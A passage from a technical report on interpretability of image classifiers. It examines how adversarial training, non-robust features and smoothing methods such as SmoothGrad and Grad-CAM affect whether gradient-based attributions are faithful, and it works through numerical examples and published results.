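where λ gets smaller as the adversary's limit ε grows. The term 1/λ is the same for every feature. It makes little difference to a large variance but can multiply a small one many times over, so the classifier puts much less weight on narrow features, although they predict the label as well as before. Ilyas and colleagues proved this only for small ε and for a relaxed adversary, who applies one linear rule to every input and has to keep to the limit only on average.

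A later paper, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), reports training runs on real data in which the adversary could push equally in all directions, more in high-variance directions, or more in low-variance ones. Training appeared to work well when the adversary pushed equally in all directions or more in low-variance ones, as one would expect if narrow features are the vulnerable ones.

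Theorem 3 compares the input gradient, which for this classifier is the list of weights w, with μ, the direction from one class average towards the other. For some choices of μ, standard training gives a gradient almost at right angles to μ. Ilyas and colleagues show that the largest possible angle is smaller after adversarial training, and they use this to explain why the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people.

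But the theorem compares only the worst cases over all possible μ, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular pair of classes. For example, if the classes differ in just one feature, the gradient is perfectly aligned under either kind of training. And people can read an aligned gradient only if they can read the difference between the class averages.

### A worked example

The following example applies the paper's formulas to numbers invented for this report. Feature 1 has an average of 1 in the positive class and a standard deviation of 1. Feature 2 has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using only feature 1 would be correct on 84.1% of inputs, and one using only feature 2 would be correct on 97.7%.

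The standard weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20. For an average member of the positive class, the score is 1 · 1 + 20 · 0.2 = 5, and feature 2 supplies 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24, so its average lies 2.24 standard deviations above zero and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

Feature 2 is also non-robust under the formal definition. After scaling, its correlation with the label is 0.89, compared with 0.71 for feature 1. An adversary who can change the input by 0.4 lowers the correlation to −0.89 for feature 2 and 0.42 for feature 1.

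An explanation that names only feature 1 therefore omits most of the decision. This might go unnoticed on ordinary inputs, where someone who guessed the classifier's answers from the sign of feature 1 would be right 84% of the time. But the explanation is very bad at predicting the effect of a small change to feature 2. Shifting feature 2 by 0.4 against the true class moves each class's average for that feature to where the other class's average was. The classifier's accuracy then drops to 9%, and guesses based on feature 1 match its answers only 24% of the time.

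Adversarial training with λ = 10 corresponds to a typical perturbation of about 0.29. The learned variances are then 1.19 and 0.137, instead of 1 and 0.01. With only two features, the relaxed adversary roughly approximates the real one, so these results are an illustration rather than a prediction.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on features 1 and 2 | 1 and 20 | 0.84 and 1.46 |
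| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | 98.7% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy after shifting feature 2 by 0.4 | 9.0% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy after the worst shift of length 0.4 | 8.9% | 70.4% |
| Feature 2's share of the average score | 80% | 26% |
| Angle between the gradient and μ | 76° | 49° |

After adversarial training, the explanation that mentions only feature 1 covers 74% of the average score, up from 20%. It is still incomplete, and the classifier now makes about seven times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs. This loss of accuracy depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution for which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, while standard training finds one that is accurate but brittle.

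### From non-robust to uninterpretable

The example has so far assumed that an interpretable explanation would leave out feature 2, which need not be true. Suppose the inputs are two medical measurements, and feature 2 is a blood reading that stays within a narrow range in each group of patients. The weights 1 and 20 then fully explain the standard classifier, and a doctor could use them to predict exactly how any change to the input would affect the score. For an average patient in the positive group, lowering the blood reading by 0.25 would reduce the score to zero. The explanation is both faithful and interpretable, even though the classifier is brittle and was trained in the standard way.

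That statement about the blood reading is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to the input that would have altered the answer. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that the difference is what the change means to people. The Gaussian model doesn't represent this meaning, since its formulas are the same whether feature 2 is a blood reading or a faint pattern across thousands of pixels.

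To conclude that a non-robust feature is uninterpretable, we therefore need two more claims. The first is that people can't see anything that the permitted changes alter. The second is the premise about redescription, that people can't come to understand such a pattern in any other way.

The first claim mostly holds for photographs, since researchers keep the changes too small to see. Goh's mixtures of a visible, predictive feature with a useless, brittle one are an exception. The relabelling experiments also support the first claim but provide no evidence for the second, since nobody tried to work out what the patterns were. In their reply to the commenters, Engstrom and colleagues describe the finding as reliance on features sensitive to patterns "imperceptible to humans", which is more careful than "incomprehensible" in the original abstract.

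Researchers still often conflate the two claims. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes non-robust features as brittle and, as a side-effect, generally not recognisable or interpretable by people, so they look like noise when isolated in an image. It illustrates this with heat maps from two classifiers of medical images, one robust and one non-robust. The robust classifier's maps look more anatomically meaningful. This reasonably describes how heat maps tend to look, and it fits the narrower claim that the conflict affects maps over input pixels. It doesn't rule out that another kind of explanation could make the same features understandable.

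It is easy to construct a non-robust feature that has a name. Suppose a camera adds faint vertical stripes to every photograph of a dog, raising or lowering each pixel value by 0.004, and adds the opposite stripes to every photograph of a cat. Swapping one set of stripes for the other in a CIFAR-10 photograph takes a change of length 0.44, which is within the usual limit of 0.5. A person looking at the photographs would not notice the stripes, but anyone could see them after subtracting the average cat from the average dog and turning up the contrast. "The network detects the camera's stripes" would then be a good explanation.

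Something similar has happened with a real network. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), researchers trained a network to tell where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. They left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random by up to 7 pixels, so that the network couldn't just match lines and textures that ran from one patch into the next. The network learned a different shortcut, based on chromatic aberration, which occurs because a camera lens focuses different wavelengths of light differently. It used the resulting traces of colour to work out each patch's position relative to the lens, and comparing the two positions made the task trivial.

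Few people would notice this effect in an ordinary photograph, but the researchers identified it and reduced the network's reliance on it by randomly dropping colour channels during training. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) later found it more automatically, by training a second network to remove shortcuts from images. People can then inspect what that network changed. For the patch task, the most prominent changes were to colour fringes along high-contrast edges. Neither experiment tested whether a perturbation within a standard limit could reverse this cue, so it is only probably non-robust in the formal sense. It does show that a network can rely on something people overlook but can understand afterwards.

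Other papers make broader claims of this kind about classifiers. In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) added noise to a network's internal units and sorted the units into robust and non-robust ones by the amount of noise. They report that both kinds carry information that people can perceive. However, this sorting does not test whether an adversary can reverse the units' correlation with the label, and some of the units may be mixtures like Goh's. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) likewise reports a model that is inherently interpretable but not robust.

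Robust features can be uninterpretable too. For example, a feature could be the total brightness of an arbitrary half of the blocks in a photograph divided into 64 squares, minus the total brightness of the other half. Photographs differ a lot in their broad areas of light and dark, so this value would vary widely between them, and a tiny perturbation could hardly affect it. If it happened to correlate with the label "dog", it would be a useful and robust feature. But describing it would mean listing the blocks, and the list would not correspond to anything about dogs.

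How often robust networks learn features like this is an empirical question. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could understand individual units in several image networks, using either real photographs that activate a unit or *feature visualisations*, which are artificial images optimised to activate it strongly. Visualisations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary version, so robustness seems to help. But the robust network did not significantly outperform GoogLeNet, an older network with standard training, and real photographs were far more helpful than visualisations for every network tested.

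The Gaussian model has only two features, so it also leaves out the length of the description, which may be the real obstacle. A list of all 3,072 weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation of a linear classifier of small colour photographs, but nobody could reason with it unless the weights formed a pattern that a person could summarise. A brittle feature made of regular stripes would therefore be easier to understand than a robust one with thousands of irregular weights.

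## Whether unsmoothed attributions of standard networks are faithful

The input gradient of a standard image classifier, drawn as a heat map, usually looks like specks scattered over both the object and the background. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the specks mark non-robust features, so the map is faithful but hard to read, and cleaning it up makes it less faithful. But a map could also look noisy because it reflects something largely unrelated to how the network makes decisions. Such a map would be neither faithful nor interpretable, and cleaning it up might not make it any less faithful.

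### Gradients that the predictions leave open

A classifier first computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, often called logits. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens if someone adds the same function g(x) to every score. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so all the probabilities stay the same for every possible input. The gradient of each score does change:

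∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

Since g can be any differentiable function, its gradient at a particular photograph can be any pattern, such as the outline of a teapot. Two networks that always make the same predictions with the same confidence can therefore have completely different heat maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single score, which many attribution methods use, means nothing on its own.

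*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities didn't change.

The obvious reply is to take the gradient of something from which g cancels. The difference between two scores is one such quantity, since (f_dog + g) − (f_cat + g) = f_dog − f_cat. With two classes this difference is the log-odds, so the input gradient as defined at the start, in terms of the log-odds of dog against cat, escapes the problem. The gradient of a probability escapes it too:

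∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

Adding ∇g to every score's gradient leaves the bracket unchanged because the probabilities sum to one. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) similarly points out that two training runs could produce networks that behave identically around an input, with the same probability gradients but very different score gradients.

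The same algebra shows where some of the specks might come from. Each score is the sum of two terms:

fᵢ(x) = log pᵢ(x) + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The second term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the decision. Standard training measures error only through the probabilities and so does not constrain this term, but the term's gradient appears in every heat map made from a single score.

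Switching to probabilities also has drawbacks. When a network is 99.9% sure of "dog" rather than "cat", the gradient of the probability has the same pattern as the gradient of the log-odds but is only about a thousandth of its size. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss, which g also doesn't affect, shrinks towards zero for confident predictions too, so random effects of training can easily swamp it. Researchers have not settled on whether to use scores or probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient methods varied a lot between the two, and scores were better for locating the relevant region.

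Srinivas and Fleuret describe a second manipulation, which does change the gradient of the loss by adding a ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but its slope along each pixel value can change by as much as 10. The network's behaviour has changed, and the gradient correctly gives the new slope. However, the ripple repeats every 0.0006 units of brightness, and neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so the slope is accurate only for changes too small for such a file to record.

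In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas argues that training controls a model's outputs, while people try to interpret its gradients and internal features. Many different gradients are compatible with the same outputs, and an invertible transformation can make a network's internal representation unintelligible without altering what the network does. A reader commented under the essay that the models in such examples differ almost only on inputs that nobody cares about. This seems right for photographs. The gradient covers all 3,072 directions in which a small colour photograph can change, and most of them lead to images that no camera would produce, where the training data do little to determine the slope.

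These arguments show that gradients could be arbitrary, but not that they are arbitrary in the networks people actually train. Srinivas and Fleuret raise this point themselves, and ask why the gradients of ordinary networks have as much visible structure as they do. To answer this, they read exp(fᵢ(x)) as an unnormalised estimate of how likely the image x is within class i. On this reading, the gradient of the score points towards images that are more typical of the class under this estimate, and it has structure to the extent that the estimate resembles the real distribution of photographs.

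To test this, they trained four 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. One was trained in the standard way, one with an extra term that improved the implicit estimate, one with a term that made it worse, and one with a penalty on the size of its gradients. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks with the better estimate and with the gradient penalty did best, and the network with the worse estimate did worst. However, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 78.0% with standard training to 72.2% with the better estimate and 76.6% with the penalty.

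Robust networks may simply cope better with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret ran a second version of the test that used all four sets of gradients to explain the standard network. The gradients of the two improved networks were better than the standard network's own at identifying the pixels it could do without. If the specks faithfully showed which pixels the standard network needed, another network's gradients should not have done better. A defender of the specks could answer that the cleaner maps probably trace the object and almost any classifier can do without the background, or that deleting pixels is the wrong test for a gradient.

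### Slopes and deletions

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but deleting an ear is a large change. Suppose that an ear adds 3 · min(e, 1) to the log-odds of "dog", where e measures how clearly the ear shows. When e = 2, the gradient is zero because making the ear slightly clearer or fainter changes nothing, yet removing the ear lowers the log-odds by 3. For a ripple, the gradient is steep, but removing the ripple barely changes the log-odds. Using the gradient to predict the effect of deletion gives the wrong answer in both cases, even though the gradient itself is correct.

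Deletion is also hard to define, because a network needs some value for every pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common conventions. The *interventional* convention replaces deleted pixels with reference values, such as black or pixels from other images, regardless of the surrounding pixels. The *conditional* convention averages over the values that are likely given the rest of the image. The two agree only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

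Each convention has a drawback. Filling an ear with black raises the validity problem described earlier, since a network that never trained on such blanks may react to the blank itself. The conditional convention avoids strange images, but it can give a high score to a feature the network ignores because that feature is correlated with one the network uses.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove-and-retrain*, which blanks the chosen pixels in the training photographs as well as the test photographs and trains a new network on the result. The new network is familiar with blanks, so any loss of accuracy reflects lost information. With this method, input gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. They had done better on other checks, and they at least change when someone randomises the network's weights.

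Shah and colleagues turned remove-and-retrain into a direct test of the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more. They rank the pixels of each photograph by the size of the gradient, taken for the score of the predicted class. They then make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, and set the rest to zero. The predictive power of each dataset is the accuracy that a new network with the same architecture reaches when it trains and is tested on that dataset. For a ranking method A,

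DiffROAR(A, k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%)

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative value means pixels with smaller gradients are more useful for classification. Shah and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting on four image benchmarks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNet-10 is a subset of ImageNet with 80,000 images in ten broad groups.

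| Benchmark | Network | DiffROAR after standard training | DiffROAR after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Largely positive |

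On the two harder benchmarks, the gradients of standard networks ranked the pixels worse than chance. Training against larger perturbations raised DiffROAR on all four benchmarks. The results were similar for gradients of the loss, so the function g that Srinivas and Fleuret add to every score can't fully explain them.

A serious objection to this test is that DiffROAR depends on the original network only through its ranking of the pixels, and otherwise measures how much information the remaining pixels carry about the label. Suppose a dog's head and its legs each identify it, and the original network uses only the head. A perfectly faithful map ranks the head first. A new network trained on the lowest-ranked pixels can learn to use the legs, and if the legs are the better clue, DiffROAR will be negative.

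Non-robust features might produce a negative DiffROAR even when the map faithfully shows hidden features. If a standard network relies on a faint pattern spread over much of the photograph, a tenth of the pixels may not be enough for a new network to learn the pattern, while the low-gradient pixels may still show the animal's outline. Shah and colleagues report qualitatively similar results without retraining, which weakens this objection a little. But those results varied more between architectures, and without retraining the blanked-out pixels are again unfamiliar to the network. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption can't be tested conclusively on real photographs, because nobody knows which features the networks have learned.

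### A block that carries no information

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determines the label. Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label.

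Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set the null block to zero, almost no predictions changed, so the networks weren't using its contents. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients singled out the digit.

They propose that this happens because of *feature leakage*, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. When they fixed the digit in the top block of every image, the standard networks' gradients highlighted only that block. They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified dataset, where each input is a row of blocks and the signal appears in one block from the first half. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a solution that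 separates the classes by the largest possible margin and whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the second half. This gradient therefore doesn't show which block in the first half contains the signal for a given input.

A still simpler classifier shows that a gradient can be faithful for small changes to the input but misleading about the effect of removing part of it. The classifier adds up five numbers, four of them zero and the other +1 or −1 according to the label. The gradient is 1 for all five numbers, which is accurate for small changes, since raising any of them by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01. But removing the nonzero number changes the score by 1, while removing any of the others changes nothing.

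The extra highlighting marks the places where the classifier would respond to a digit if there were one. People can easily understand this, so the highlighting isn't a hidden feature here either. A dog may appear anywhere in a photograph, so the same effect could spread the gradient over the background even if the classifier used no incomprehensible pattern. It is unknown how much of the speckle in real heat maps comes from leakage.

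### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

Some attribution methods try to overcome the limits of the gradient by comparing the input with a *baseline*, such as a black image or typical training data. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and gives feature j the score

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

SHAP reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in output, averaged over the possible orders. Both methods are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline. Both are also *linear*, so if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

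Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties don't help with an ordinary question about the model. A user wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user answers correctly, and let the sensitivity be the same for the second behaviour. Then for every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its scores,

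specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing at random achieves equality. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

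Suppose a model f has one feature, with input 1 and baseline 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). One such model is f(t) = t. Another rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.8, then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at t = 1. Both models get an attribution of 1, but increasing the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both.

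The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the changes are small enough. Complete and linear methods fail even at this, because their scores depend on the model's behavior at the baseline, far from the input.

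The theorem is about the worst case, but a user has one particular network that nobody designed to be misleading. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the models can be quite simple. On the three image datasets, every method they tried, including plain gradients, was close to random.

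The image result is directly relevant to the specks because it suggests that a pixel's gradient is a poor guide to what happens when that pixel becomes moderately brighter or darker. But a single pixel hardly affects an image classifier's output, and smaller changes sometimes had no effect detectable within the computer's precision. An adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixel values together, so errors in the individual slopes may average out, and the gradient may still be a good guide to the effect of the combined change.

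The theorem isn't specific to standard training. Bilodeau and colleagues note that it still holds when the user knows that the model's slope never exceeds some limit, so training a network to be less steep isn't enough to exempt it. The theorem also doesn't rule out getting faithful answers from a trained model, since the user can run the model on many altered inputs. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a specified size more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the model's slope is at most 1. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works for a precise question about a few features but not for a map of the whole photograph.

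### When a gradient tells people something

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Suppose a person knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions F. The prediction at x₀ rules out the functions that give a different value there, and the explanation rules out more. They call the explanation *informative* if the functions that remain are, as a group, strictly worse at fitting random labels than the functions that remained before it. The measure is the Rademacher complexity,

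Rₙ(F) = E[ max (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ], with the maximum over all f in F

where the n inputs xᵢ are random and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin.

If F contains all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the gradient is not informative. Given any function that fits the random labels, one can bend it in a tiny region around x₀ until it has the required gradient there, without affecting its values at the other inputs. The same is true of functions that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep ripples. The gradient becomes informative if two constants α and β limit how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes:

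‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ α and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖ for all x and y

A limit on steepness alone isn't enough.

By a standard result in calculus, the second limit also bounds the error in the gradient's prediction, which is at most βr²/2 for a change of length r. If people will tolerate an error of 0.5 in the log-odds, the gradient is guaranteed to be faithful for adversarial changes of length 0.5 when β is at most 4. Covering an ear might be a change of length 5, which would require β to be at most 0.04. The same gradient can therefore easily be faithful for adversarial changes but not for covering an ear.

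Standard training sets no explicit limit on either constant, so it guarantees neither kind of faithfulness. But the limits don't have to come from training. Günther and colleagues show that, if the steepness is bounded, a gradient is also informative when it is guaranteed to change only slowly within some distance of x₀. Someone could in principle check this for a trained network, one photograph at a time. The result therefore supports the claim that standard training doesn't guarantee good explanations, but not the claim that it makes them impossible.

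A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. Günther and colleagues point out that repeating the prediction as its own explanation is perfectly faithful but adds no information. For models that are sums of single-feature functions, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, yet its scores are uninformative if those functions can be complicated enough. Their analysis covers tabular data. They leave images to future work, although they expect a connection with the cleaner gradients of robust networks.

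### What the specks are evidence of

The specks probably come both from hidden features and from slopes that training leaves undetermined. Some must reflect features the network uses, because the perturbations in the relabelling experiments came from following the gradient. Others are probably accidents of a single network, as Nakkiran's perturbations suggested.

The appearance of a heat map doesn't reveal how much of its pattern comes from the data. Comparing networks trained from different random starting weights would help, because a pattern that recurs in most of them is likely to come from the data. A pattern found in only one network could still affect that network's decisions, so it would also be necessary to change the marked pixels by a stated amount and check whether the log-odds move as the map predicts.

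This leaves a gap in Ilyas and colleagues' argument, because a raw gradient map can be hard to read and still misrepresent what the prediction depends on, at least for input changes of the size people usually ask about.

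## What smoothing and other interpretability constraints remove

Raw gradient maps are hard to read, so researchers often process them or constrain the explanation to look more like a picture. Ilyas and colleagues object to these constraints, or "priors": SmoothGrad, which averages many heat maps, and those used in feature visualisation and in reconstructing images from a network's internal activations. Grad-CAM is also relevant because it is popular and its maps are very smooth.

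All these methods describe a surrogate for the network, a simpler or smoother function. The surrogates and what they leave out differ a lot between methods.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed adding random noise to a photograph many times, computing a heat map for each noisy copy, and averaging the maps. For the input gradient of the score s, with N copies, this gives

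SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∇s(x + gₙ)

where every value in the noise gₙ comes from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. According to the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), σ is usually 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values.

Averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average. With enough copies, the SmoothGrad map is therefore the gradient of another function, s̃(x) = E[s(x + g)], the network's average score over noisy versions of x. The map is faithful to s̃ for small changes to the input. Its faithfulness to s depends on how similar the two functions are.

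We can treat the score as a sum of waves such as sin(mt), where t measures how far the photograph has moved in some direction. Averaging over the noise multiplies the height of each wave by exp(−σ²m²/2), so SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter, shrinking fast waves more than slow ones. With σ = 0.15, a slow wave with m = 2 keeps 96% of its height, and a fast one with m = 20 keeps 1%.

"Fast" refers to how quickly the score changes as the pixel values change, not to how fine a pattern looks in the photograph. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging it changes nothing, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). SmoothGrad would still give weights of 1 and 20 for the two-feature classifier described earlier, and it would still show the camera's faint stripes for a linear detector of them. So SmoothGrad doesn't automatically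 remove non-robust features.

Smoothing does not necessarily remove non-robust features, even when the noise is much larger than an adversarial perturbation. In a CIFAR-10 photograph, noise with σ = 0.15 has a total length of about 8, far above the usual adversarial limit of 0.5. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and in any one of them it typically moves the photograph by only 0.15, which is less than an adversary can. A non-robust feature fades from the average if the network's response to it changes a lot over that distance, or if noise elsewhere in the photograph disrupts the response. Both are quite possible in a deep network, but non-robustness implies neither.

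Adding noise to make the copies can push a very dark or very bright pixel to a value that no image file allows. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these impossible values as a separate source of noise and finds it in almost every SmoothGrad map, at a level of up to 12.62%. Unless the network was trained on noisy photographs, its response to the noisy copies may also fail the validity condition. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also made the maps cleaner, and that the maps were clearest when noise was used in both training and the explanation.

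The user also has to choose σ, and each choice gives a different surrogate. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-Based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2024) shows that different choices can lead to inconsistent explanations of the same prediction.

### Penalties for unnatural pictures

In feature visualisation, maximising a unit's activation a(x) alone on a standard network tends to produce something like television static. Researchers therefore maximise

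a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images, such as the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its strength. The surrogate here is the whole expression. At its maximum, ∇a = λ∇R, so the unit would respond even more strongly if the image changed in the directions that the penalty discourages.

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of a row of 32 pixels, and responds equally to a wave that repeats every 16 pixels and one that repeats every 2. With the squared-difference penalty, the best image contains the coarse wave about 26 times as strongly as the fine one. A person looking at it would conclude that the unit detects only the coarse wave. Goh found that fine-grained patterns in CIFAR-10 tend to be less robust than coarse ones, so this penalty is more likely than SmoothGrad to hide non-robust features systematically.

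*Representation inversion* starts from a photograph x and looks for another image x′ that produces nearly the same internal activations g(x). It minimises

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² + λR(x′)

Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt their training photographs from a network's activations without a penalty. Most of the images rebuilt with a standard network still looked like their random starting points, so such a network can evidently produce nearly the same activations for two pictures that look clearly different to people.

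A penalty steers the search towards whichever of the matching pictures looks most natural. If the result resembles the original photograph, a reader may attribute the resemblance to the network when it comes partly from the penalty. This is probably the strongest support for Ilyas and colleagues' claim about constraints, because the experiment without a penalty shows that the part people can't see was enough to train a classifier. The penalised picture does produce those activations, though, and it misleads only if people take it for a full account of what the network detects.

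### Coarse maps from the last layer

Grad-CAM avoids the fine detail by not going back to the pixels at all. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many *channels*, each of which is a small grid of activations. In a ResNet-50 looking at a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the grids are only 7 by 7. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), let Z be the number of positions, and let S be the score of the class. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each channel:

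αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then computes Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ for every position, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph.

For a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among positions in the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant, before it sets negative values to zero. The network averages each channel over its positions and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. The weights αₖ are therefore the network's own weights divided by Z, and the grid values add up to the class score minus the constant. For networks with several layers after the last convolution, this division is only an approximation.

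Setting negative values to zero removes the evidence against the class. More importantly, the map doesn't describe how the pixels produced the activations. Each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, and its activations depend on an even larger area. If the cell over a dog's head is bright, the network may have used the snout or a faint texture in the same place, and the map would look the same. The cell's brightness still includes the contribution of non-robust features, so Grad-CAM doesn't remove them, but people will naturally attribute the brightness to the snout. This fits the narrower version of the claim, about maps over input pixels.

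### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure how much these methods simplify a map and what this costs in faithfulness. They measure complexity by how finely the map varies across the image. A heat map can be broken down into waves across its width and height, and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. Their *expected frequency* is the average

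EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Expected frequency is low for a map with a few large blobs and high for a speckled one. It is computed after the gradients are ranked by size, so only their order affects it.

For faithfulness, they define the *explanation gap* between a network f and a surrogate f̃ as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the training data. Few explanation methods state what their surrogate is, so the gap is difficult to compute directly. As a proxy, Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the raw gradient and that of the explanation.

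The argument for the proxy again treats the network's function as a sum of waves. The gradient of sin(mt) is m · cos(mt), so taking a gradient amplifies fast waves, while averaging over noisy copies damps them. The gap between the network and a smoothed surrogate should therefore consist mostly of fast waves. Mehrpanah and colleagues also argue that sharp changes in the function appear as fine spatial detail in the gradient map when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs. They derive this link using kernel methods, a simpler family of models, and advise caution about applying it to deep networks. The link also doesn't cover fine detail that arises without sharp changes. For example, a linear detector of fine stripes has a finely detailed gradient map even though its function has no fast waves.

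Mehrpanah and colleagues trace much of the fine detail to the *ReLU*, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has a sharp corner at zero. They replaced it with a rounded version,

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. They trained networks on four image datasets, with ten random starts for each, and the expected frequency rose on average as β increased.

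They then compared explanation methods on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, averaging over 1,000 images. Lower is better in every column.

| Explanation | Complexity, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | Complexity, smoothed network (β = 0.9) | Gap, smoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | .390 | .000 | .202 | .000 |
| SmoothGrad | .286 | .104 | .196 | .005 |
| Grad-CAM | .293 | .097 | .177 | .025 |
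| Integrated gradients | .396 | .007 | .205 | .003 |

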